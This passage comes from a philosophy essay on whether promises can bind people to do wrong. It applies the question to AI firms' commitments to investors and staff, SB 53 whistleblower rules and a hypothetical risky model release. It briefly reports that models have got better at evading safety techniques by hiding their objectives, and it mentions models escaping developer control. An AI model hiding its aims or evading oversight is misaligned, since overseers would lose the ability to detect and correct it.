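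Unlike orders, promises serve the people who make and accept them, not an organisation. Owens sees no reason why people's interest in having authority over one another should never extend to acts the promisor already has a duty not to do, as with the twice-promised book. But he allows that some acts may be so abhorrent that being able to create a duty to do them has no value, at least for its own sake, and he leaves open which acts those are.

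The two sides are closer than they look, since Shiffrin and Owens could agree that a promise to commit a massacre is void and that the promise of the book to Ada binds. The cases in between are harder, and many are more ordinary than a robbery. In one of his examples, a member of a philosophy department has promised the chair, who wants to keep up morale, not to tell anyone that the department will almost certainly not get a new post. If the other members ought to know, it is unclear whether she can still owe the chair her silence. Calling the silence "inherently wrong" would not settle the question, because whether it is wrong depends on the circumstances.

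### Reasons that a promise can strengthen

Riedener and Schwind think they can do without the idea of an inherently wrong act. They begin with ordinary promises. When Alice tells Brandon that she will be at the pub at eight, she also conveys, usually without saying so, a reason for going that concerns him, for example that they would enjoy a drink together. They call this reason the point of the promise.

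On their account, Alice's promise strengthens the reason she already had, rather than creating one from nothing, and protects it by excluding some of the reasons against going, such as a sudden wish to stay in. This explains why she has to stay for a drink and cannot leave at one minute past eight, and why she need not go at all if a curfew prevents them from drinking.

They compare this strengthening to multiplication. Someone who promises to pass on another person's regards acquires a very slight duty, whereas someone who promises an imprisoned friend to look after her daughter acquires a very serious one. Adding the same weight with every promise could not account for both duties. If a promise doubled the weight of the existing reason, for example, a weight of 1 would become 2 and a weight of 100 would become 200.

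Now suppose that Theo has applied for a job, and Uma promises to improve his chances by killing Vincent, another applicant. If something would help Theo, that is usually a reason for Uma to do it. But her duty not to kill excludes that reason when she is considering murder, so she may not count it in favour of killing Vincent. Riedener and Schwind also assume that a promise cannot strengthen a reason on which the promisor may not act. Uma's promise therefore gives her no duty to kill. In terms of the arithmetic, it multiplies zero, so even thirty such promises would give her no duty.

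### What Uma owes Theo instead

Shiffrin would agree so far, but Riedener and Schwind think that something is left of Uma's promise. Its point was to help Theo find work, which is a good reason for doing other things. Suppose that she and Theo both sincerely believed that one may kill for a friend, and then realise that this is false. Theo can still ask her to help in some other way, perhaps by proofreading his cover letter. Her duty to do so is second-best, like the father's duty not to smoke again after his lapse at the party.

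A promise made for an immoral purpose does not bind, and it creates no duty to do something else instead. Suppose Rachel and Ted know that their friend Josh will ask to borrow their car on Friday. They have borrowed his for years, so they would have to say yes. Ted promises Rachel that he will take the car to the mechanic on Wednesday, purely so that they will not have it on Friday. If he thinks better of it, he need not take the car on Wednesday or Thursday, or help Rachel avoid Josh in any other way. Taking a car to a mechanic is harmless, so anyone who looked only for inherently wrong acts would find nothing wrong with the promise.

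This also resolves Sidgwick's worry that people could escape their duties by making promises. Dan promised Ben not to pay Carla what he owed her. If the point was to spite Carla, or to let Dan keep the money, Ben has no claim on Dan.

Riedener and Schwind treat conflicting promises in the same way. Ottoline promises her bicycle to Bertrand and then to Ludwig, and has equal reason to give it to either. Her promise to Bertrand excludes her reason for giving it to Ludwig, so she should give it to Bertrand, but she may owe Ludwig the loan of her unicycle. An earlier promise does not always take priority. If Xiao has agreed to have coffee with Wilfred and is then invited to tea with the Queen, his promise to Wilfred excludes some reasons for missing the coffee but not one as good as that, so he can validly accept the invitation.

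Xiao's case also shows that the difficulty is now in deciding which reasons a given duty excludes, rather than whether an act is wrong in itself. The duty not to kill excludes Theo's interest in a job. It is less obvious which reasons a duty not to expose people to a slight risk would exclude, and Riedener and Schwind give no general rule.

What Sam owes also depends on how we describe the point of his promise. He might owe his friends help finding honest work if the point was to help them out of poverty, but he owes them nothing if it was to get the bank's money. The friends probably never said which it was. Riedener and Schwind would look to the context of the conversation, but a conversation about robbing a bank may fit both descriptions.

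The example of Uma is persuasive partly because Theo meant well. If he had known that killing Vincent was wrong, it would be harder to believe that he could ask afterwards for help with his cover letter. Thomson's question about the promisee's fault seems to matter here, and one could add it to their account without changing the rest.

Owens would object to something more basic. He thinks a person can wrong someone just by breaking a promise, even if there was no other reason to keep it, which he calls a bare wronging. Suppose Yuri promises Zora to count the blades of grass in his garden, and both know this is useless. If he still owes her the count, a promise can bind without any earlier reason to strengthen, and excluding that reason would not be enough to show that an immoral promise is void. Riedener and Schwind admit that their account would then be wrong.

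They answer with promises that have lost their point. Leo promised a model ship to Karen, who collected them. She has since lost interest, and the ship would only gather dust in her attic. If she insists anyway, they think Leo may ignore her. Most people would agree that he may keep the ship. But a believer in bare wrongings could say that Leo does break a promise, and that it matters so little that nobody would bother to ask for forgiveness.

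### Two objections from 2025

In a recent reply, *Promises and Consent*, Heir (2025) considers whether someone who justifiably refuses to keep a promise may still owe something. Heir discusses a promise to have sex, which Liberto thinks the promisee ought to reject because it gives him control over a decision that should belong entirely to the promisor. Heir argues that if the promise meant "whether or not I consent at the time", the promisor's right to bodily integrity would defeat the duty to keep it, but she might still owe something else. Similarly, someone who promises a friend a kidney no matter what and then changes his mind might have to help look after her once she has had a transplant from someone else.

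But Heir thinks this misreads a sexual promise. If the promisor no longer wanted sex and apologised, the right answer would be that she had nothing to apologise for. So the promise was conditional on her consent all along, and when the condition fails it is as if she had never promised. Liberto had objected that a promise with such a condition would not be a promise. Heir replies that it still limits the promisor's reasons for refusing, because she can no longer justify a refusal merely by the attraction of some other plan, such as a party with friends.

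If this is right, whether a justified refusal leaves a residual duty depends on what the promise covered. Where the promise's meaning is unclear, Heir recommends the less morally troubling reading, much as American courts prefer to read an ambiguous statute in a way that avoids constitutional doubts. This helps with promises like the keeper's promise to return the sword, but not with Sam's or Uma's, because they promised to do the wrong itself.

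Even so, we can borrow the test. Suppose Sam's friends have given up crime, and he apologises to them for staying home. They would surely tell him not to be silly, and might thank him. That favours Shiffrin, though Owens could say that people often make light of wrongs they have forgiven.

The other reply challenges the assumption, which several of these writers share, that people have a natural power to create duties by declaration. Murphy rejects it in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, a paper for a New York University colloquium in September 2025. He argues mainly against Joseph Raz, who held that we have this power because it is desirable for us to have it.

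Murphy accepts powers that rest on actual rules. A dean can suspend students for protesting in the library if the university's rules say so, even if a faculty committee might do the job better. Where no such rules exist, Raz infers that people have a power from the fact that it would be desirable for them to have it. Murphy calls this "an extraordinary, and an entirely undefended, move". By the same reasoning, governments would have a moral power to impose duties on their subjects if it would be good for governments to have it. Watson had argued that powers of this kind are everywhere, but Murphy thinks that orders, gifts and invitations all depend on social practices.

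Murphy's objection also seems to threaten Shiffrin and Owens, though he treats them as separate cases, because they too explain promising by the good that the power to promise does people. If the objection succeeds, we cannot study the limits of a natural power to find out whether Sam's promise bound him. We would have to ask which rules of promising people have, or ought to have.

Murphy accepts that his position conflicts with common sense, which holds that we owe it to the promisee to keep a promise. He thinks a theory based on social practice has to deny this. Sam's friends would then have no special complaint when he stayed home, but neither would anyone else whose friend broke a promise. That is a serious drawback, even if the theory explains why the robbers have no grievance.

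### Agreement about the act

None of these writers thinks Sam should drive the car or Uma should kill Vincent. Shiffrin and Watson find no duty to the promisee that could count in favour of the wrong. Gilbert thinks Sam has an obligation but morality forbids him to fulfil it. Riedener and Schwind hold that Uma may not treat Theo's prospects as a reason for murder.

Owens gives promises the most weight, since he thinks a serious enough promise can justify a minor wrong. But he thinks a promise probably could not justify robbing a bank, because the duty not to rob protects such important interests.

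## What AI companies have promised investors and staff

The company head in the earlier examples told her investors that she would seek the highest return on their money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised billions of dollars while warning that AI could be dangerous, and they told their investors something quite different. If a manager's duty comes from a promise, then at these companies it depends on what they said before they took the money.

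### OpenAI's warning to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which is not a duty any court would recognise. In 2019 it set up a profit-making subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors. OpenAI said that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

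The subsidiary's operating agreement, its contract with investors, warned them more bluntly that they could lose everything and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It explained that nobody could know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under the agreement, the company's duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and it had no obligation ever to make one.

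Hasnas's argument depends on the condition that investors attach to their money, but here the company set the condition, and it favoured the mission. An investor who signed this agreement could not say that OpenAI broke its word by giving up profit for safety. He might say that nobody took the warning literally, since Microsoft committed about $13 billion and companies do not usually donate on that scale. But no one could reasonably find a commitment to profit in a document that disclaims one. Easterbrook and Fischel could point to what investors expected, but they would have to explain why a private expectation should prevail over a written warning.

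In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have nearly wiped out the other investors. The board gave way and Altman returned. The rule that ranked the mission above profit was therefore of little use to the directors once most of the staff were ready to quit.

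### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a Delaware public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. It dropped the caps on returns and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control, with a stake of about a quarter.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, to let this go ahead, because state attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Their main conditions on safety were these:

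1. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider the shareholders' financial interests.
2. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
3. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions, and can even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
4. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he may observe the company's board meetings.

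The first condition goes further than benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance profit against other interests. It also reverses the position in an ordinary Delaware company, because an OpenAI director would be at fault if she let profit influence a decision about safety. Investors cannot claim that she promised them otherwise, because these terms were in place when they received their shares in the restructuring.

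But the new rule is narrower than the operating agreement, which put the mission above profit in everything. The directors must now ignore profit only on safety and security questions. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on who decides what counts as a safety question. Few people would dispute that releasing a model that can help make weapons is one, but directors might treat the choice between using computing power for safety research and using it for new products as an ordinary business decision.

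The Foundation is also less separate from the company than the conditions might suggest. Fried and Reiter note that the Foundation has appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so almost the same people run the business and supervise it.

Fried and Reiter worry more that the Foundation will be too zealous. They call its directors "self-appointed mission guardians" who can sacrifice investors' money without answering to the investors. They argue that the restructuring did little to reduce that risk.

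Fried and Reiter's main precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their holdings, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the sales they wanted to stop. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board may have done much the same in 2023, since some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors.

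This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks a power to refuse is enough, but the evidence is thin. It comes from only two companies, and the Ben & Jerry's dispute was about politics, not danger. Fried and Reiter say only that OpenAI's board acted "apparently in part" for safety reasons. The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and according to Fortune (2026), former directors have since testified that he misled them.

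### What Anthropic told people who bought its shares

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the founders wanted a legal form that would commit the company to safety and still allow investors a profit. They did not think the form was enough on its own because, as Anthropic says on its website, it lets directors consider people other than investors but does not make directors directly accountable to them. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave the trust a special class of shares that lets it elect directors.

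Before first selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, mentions the statutory duty to balance and gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Buyers could therefore learn from the cover that the directors would not serve shareholders alone.

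This balance differs from OpenAI's rule because Anthropic's directors must give stockholders' financial interests some weight even on questions of safety, although the law lets them decide how much. Courts have said little about how directors should do this. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) reported the Delaware Court of Chancery's first decision on public benefit corporations only in August 2026.

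The people who bought shares also got little power over the directors. Only one of the five classes of common stock was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held by a company the seven founders own carries 50.1% of the votes.

Before the filing, Fried and Reiter thought investors were safer at Anthropic than at OpenAI because a large enough majority of stockholders could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had chosen, a power they call a kill switch. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the new structure lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, insiders now hold most of that power, and outside investors have to trust them to be careful and to make money.

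The prospectus, the part of the filing written for buyers, also warned that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to make it harder for anyone to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It also warned that the directors' wider responsibilities may conflict with financial performance and so affect the value of the shares.

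The warnings about catastrophe are more unusual. The filing says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) collects other examples. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a model with bad aims could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result". The filing adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Outsiders would then bear most of the loss, as in the earlier example of the $50 billion company.

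Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk warnings, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. She highlights Anthropic's admission that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for AI. The complaint is reasonable, since the law requires an S-1 to inform buyers about risks to their money, and this one presents extinction as a risk to the share price.

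In these passages Anthropic warns of risks without promising to be careful. Companies list risks partly so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding any. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. He also takes the filing to mean that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A buyer could therefore have concluded both that the company might hold back for safety's sake and that it could not do so for long without losing to its rivals. The first conclusion is enough to defeat a claim that Anthropic promised to put profit first, but it would not help a member of the public who complained that Anthropic had been reckless.

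### Meta and other ordinary companies

Most companies that build advanced AI are ordinary corporations. One of them, Meta, has also told investors that profit does not always come first. When it went public as Facebook in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to prospective shareholders that it had been built to accomplish a social mission and did not create services to make money. In November 2017, after criticism over disinformation on Facebook, he told investors that extra spending on security would significantly reduce profits, and that "protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits".

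Nothing in Meta's legal form supports these statements. Zuckerberg's words are compatible with Laster's ruling in the McRitchie case, since a company that drives its users away will not prosper for long. He also controls a majority of the votes, so any shareholders who objected could not replace him.

Meta warns in its annual reports that its AI products may produce harmful or illegal content and bring lawsuits and regulation. This is a much milder warning than Anthropic's. In February 2025 Meta published a framework for its most advanced models. It said that Meta would stop developing a system that posed a critical risk, meaning that the system could uniquely enable a catastrophe, if Meta could not reduce that risk. Meta can revise this policy, but it has still warned any investor who read the framework that it might abandon a product.

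Google's founders also told investors, in their letter for the company's 2004 share sale, that they believed shareholders would be better served by a company that does good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". The words "short term" keep the statement within Delaware law.

A company's legal form can also change. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up that status by May 2024, so anyone relying on the status alone would have had to keep checking it.

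### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. No particular incident prompted the decision. If the company is not satisfied by January, it may wait longer. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety work and was moving more than 100 others.

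Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They had cost $83 each in a sale that raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The price rise is poor evidence that shareholders will accept caution whenever it costs them money. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and may explain some of the buying. A stolen model would also be a disaster for shareholders, so protecting the weights serves them as well as the public. An investor who cared only about his return could approve of this delay, but he would have more reason to object if Anthropic shelved a finished, secure and lawful product because it endangered strangers.

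Buyers may also have known about the delay already. The prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month for security, possibly the same one. If it was, Amodei's announcement mostly added that the delay would last longer and have a second purpose.

Amodei (2026) went further in the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. Grotius would probably class the remark about stopping as a statement of intention, since Amodei addressed it to readers in general and gave none of them a right to hold him to it. But because it was public, people who buy the shares from now on can hardly say they expected Anthropic to carry on regardless.

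No shareholder is known to have sued over the delay, and no investor in an AI company is known to have claimed in court that the company broke a promise to them by being cautious. The closest example is from November 2023, when Reuters reported that some of OpenAI's investors were considering legal action against the board that had dismissed Altman. They did not sue, and the warning they had accepted would have made it hard to win.

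Lawsuits about companies' missions and safety have generally accused companies or their directors of neglecting those aims, rather than of putting them ahead of profit. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, claimed that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by pursuing profit, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, Fortune reports. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for neglecting safety before two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. In the Ben & Jerry's affair, an American pension fund sued Unilever for allegedly concealing the Ben & Jerry's directors' plan from investors, and a judge dismissed the case.

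The absence of such claims does not prove that one would fail. Until November investors could not buy Anthropic's shares on a stock exchange, and private investors have other ways to press a chief executive, such as declining to fund the next round. Still, without such claims, anyone arguing about a promise to maximise profit at an AI company has no judgment to rely on. Some investors may instead pay less for the shares, a possibility that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised in June because of the company's public benefit status.

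### Promises of silence at OpenAI

AI companies and their staff also make promises to each other. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem. In May 2024, people who knew the team's work told the press that it had never received close to that amount. Researchers who joined because of the announcement might fairly have felt that OpenAI had broken a promise to them, whatever their contracts said.

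In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

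Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic later admitted that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them.

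Because OpenAI released the people who had signed from their promises, no court had to decide whether the promises were enforceable. The signers had stayed silent until then, and nobody can say what they would otherwise have told the public.

In July 2024 whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements. In the letter, which the Washington Post published, they alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and required them to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids obstructing anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI answered that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC has not published any finding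 that the allegations were true.

### Why the law will not uphold them

A promise of silence is unlike Sam's promise to drive the getaway car, because keeping quiet is usually not wrong. AI companies also have good reasons to ask for silence. Anthropic delayed its training to protect its model weights, which would be worth little to it if any employee could give them away. If we look only for acts that are wrong in themselves, as Grotius did, we will find nothing wrong with a confidentiality agreement.

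An employee's promise of silence may hide a danger from the people at risk. They did not agree to the promise and may not know it exists, so they cannot protect themselves or ask anyone to release the employee. Outsiders often have no other way to learn of the danger, since only the staff have seen the tests. For this reason, courts long ago stopped enforcing such promises in serious cases. In Gartside v Outram (1856), a firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing dealings with its customers that he said were fraudulent. The English judge held that "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity".

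In the American case Lachman v. Sperry-Sun (1972), the owners of an oil well hired a company to survey it and made the company promise to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted and was drawing oil from under a neighbour's land. The surveyors told the neighbours, and the owners sued them for breach of contract. A federal appeal court refused to enforce the promise, because doing so would have helped the owners conceal a wrong against the neighbours.

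In both cases the hidden conduct was unlawful, or allegedly so. An employee who knew about a dangerous but lawful AI system would have had to persuade a judge that public policy clearly outweighed the contract, and would have learned whether the judge agreed only after speaking out. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

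California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, roughly companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not make or enforce a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. They may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate. They may also report breaches of the act, and the company may not punish them for any of these reports. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

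The legislature has done the weighing that a judge would otherwise do after the event. It has decided that a grave enough danger outweighs the company's interest in secrecy, even if the company has broken no law. The rest of the contract stands, so the employee must still keep the company's trade secrets from competitors. The act stops the company from holding her to silence but doesn't require her to speak. Whether she has a moral duty to do so is a separate question.

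### Disclosures that SB 53 leaves out

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. If an employee finds that a chatbot encourages some vulnerable users to harm themselves, the problem is serious but probably falls outside the definition, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents.

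The protection is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer on another team who comes across a worrying result. It does not cover contractors or unpaid advisers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have included them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Other employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 bars frontier developers from overriding by contract, but that law mainly protects reports of suspected illegality.

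SB 53's largest omission is public disclosure. It does not protect an employee who takes her evidence to a newspaper or publishes it herself, even if the attorney general has ignored her report. A company could therefore still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement allowed the reports that the act protects and complied with other laws, such as California's rule that separation agreements may not stop people discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. SB 53 would not have secured the freedom to criticise OpenAI openly, which Kokotajlo gave up his equity to keep.

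## Could a promise to investors oblige an AI executive to endanger the public?

OpenAI and Anthropic warned their investors that safety might cost them money, but the imaginary company head did not. She promised to seek the highest return, and her investors gave her money on that condition. The most profitable thing she can do now is release an AI system that would put strangers in grave danger.

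### What the promise requires

Sam could keep his promise to the bank robbers only by helping with a robbery, but the company head has kept her promise to investors for years by making good products and controlling costs. Her promise requires her to endanger people only if every safer course pays less and "the highest return" means the highest return whatever the harm to others.

| What she does | Average value of the company | Chance of a disaster that kills a million people | Average number of deaths |
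|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the system now | $60 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Releases it after another year of safety work | $58 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Never releases it | $50 billion | None | 0 |

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000 deaths on average, or 1,000 "expected deaths". The term can mislead, because most likely nobody will die, and if the disaster happens, a million people will die.

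If the extra year cost the investors nothing, she could protect the public and still keep her promise. Riedener and Schwind hold that a promisor may substitute another action if the reason behind the promise favours it at least as much. In their example, Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can spot her at a rally, and she may wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat if she tells him in time. The extra year costs $2 billion, so it does not quite meet that standard. But the investors' interests conflict with the public's only over that $2 billion, not over the whole $60 billion. Hardly anyone can forecast a company's value to within a few per cent, so she could often say honestly that she does not know which option pays more.

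Her case is still harder than Sam's because her promise was respectable, her investors had no bad purpose, and the wrong appears only when one compares her options. The argument that she has no duty to release the system now has six steps.

1. She promised to seek the highest return, and the investors paid on that condition. This is part of the example.
2. Releasing the system now pays more than anything else she could do. This is also part of the example.
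3. Therefore her promise, read literally, requires her to release it now. This is an inference, and Hughes would reject it, because he thinks such a promise extends only to what morality permits.
4. Releasing it now would wrong the public. This is an inference from philosophical work on risk.
5. Nobody can acquire a duty to wrong other people by making a promise. Grotius and Shiffrin hold versions of this, and Gilbert and Owens deny it.
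6. Therefore she has no duty to the investors to release it now. This is an inference from the other steps.

One might also blame her for promising so much. Liberman thinks it is wrong to promise when one's doubts are about oneself rather than outside circumstances, and that many campaign promises are of this kind. If the company head suspected from the start that she would not be willing to put profit before safety, she should have said so. But a promise can be wrong to make and still bind. Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, compares such promises to having a child merely out of boredom, which is wrong but still leaves the parents obliged to look after the child.

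### When a chance of harm is a wrong

The claim that releasing the system would wrong the public needs defending, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 it would kill nobody. People impose small risks on each other all the time. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, mentions driving to work, when the brakes might fail, and using an electrical appliance, which might short-circuit and start a fire. A ban on imposing any risk of death would rule out both. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, therefore considers both people's right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm and the rights of those who impose risks.

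*Absolutist AI* (2023) considers how someone who accepts a strict duty not to kill can ever drive to the supermarket, given the small chance of killing someone on the way. It proposes multiplying the chance of violating the duty by the gravity of the violation, and rounding the result to zero if it is small enough. The risk of the drive then rounds to zero, so the value of the shopping can justify it. The paper rejects rounding small probabilities to zero on their own, because a small chance of killing one person would then be no worse than the same chance of killing a billion.

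This method gives a clear answer for the company head, because 1,000 expected deaths are too many to ignore, even if a 1 in 1,000 chance seems small. The release after a year of safety work, with one expected death, is harder to judge. A popular new car probably causes more deaths than that, and most people do not think it is wrong to sell one.

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies similar reasoning to real AI companies. In his example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström was writing in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. He argued that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had even more reason for restraint than the driver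 because far more lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman had not asked the people he might be endangering.

Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers dispute whether one should multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. This doubt applies less to the company head's 1 in 1,000, since people routinely take precautions against events that are no more likely.

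However, she could not really know that the chance was 1 in 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the only clear cases of known probabilities are idealised ones, such as dice we assume are fair. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that anyone deciding about a risk must allow for this ignorance and for doubts about morality. Its proposed test, which depends less on numbers, is that it is wrong to risk causing harm that no one could realistically repair.

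The company fails this test. Even if it kept its whole value of $60 billion after the disaster, it could pay only $60,000 for each victim, and no payment repairs a death. The test may be too strict for every risk of death, since a careful driver cannot repair a death either. It probably needs a minimum level of risk below which it does not apply, like the rounding in *Absolutist AI*.

The public has also not agreed to the risk. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person affected is impractical, because giving everyone a veto would stop most large projects. He instead wants well-informed voters to decide, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. Investors cannot consent on the public's behalf, because they agreed to risk only their own money.

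These points make a strong case that releasing the system now would wrong the public. The average toll is high, nobody could compensate for it, the people in danger have not consented, and a year's work would remove nearly all the risk. The executive would wrong them even if no disaster followed, just as a taxi driver who jumps the bridge and lands safely has wronged his passengers. Häggström recalls that the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 although its physicists had not quite ruled out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was impossible, but the people who ordered the test did not know it then.

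### What each account implies

Grotius, Thomson and the others wrote about murders, robberies and borrowed books, so we can only infer what they would say about the company head. None of them would tell her to release the system now, but they disagree about whether she has a duty to the investors that she ought not to fulfil. Whether she has such a duty depends partly on what the investors asked for. Most investors wanted a good return and said nothing about danger. But suppose one investor, Felix, asked for the highest return whatever the danger to other people, and she agreed and took his money.

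| Account | Does she have a duty to the ordinary investors to release the system now? | Does she have one to Felix? | What does she owe them if she refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grotius | No, if everyone assumed that her products would be reasonably safe | No, because nobody has the right to do what he asked | Compensation, if she promised carelessly |
| Shiffrin | Probably not | No | An admission that she should not have presented her promise to Felix as binding |
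| Thomson | Yes, but it would be wrong to fulfil it | No, because he was at fault in accepting | Often compensation to the ordinary investors, and nothing to Felix |
| Gilbert | Yes, but not a moral one | Yes, but not a moral one | An answer to their complaints |
| Owens | Probably not | Perhaps | Perhaps a request for Felix's forgiveness |
| Riedener and Schwind | No | No | The best return she can earn safely |

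Grotius's main argument concerns acts that are unlawful in themselves, and releasing software is not such an act. His remarks about mistaken promises fit the promises to ordinary investors better. Felix's terms left no room for an unspoken assumption about safety, but they included the wrong itself, so the main argument applies directly to the promise made to him.

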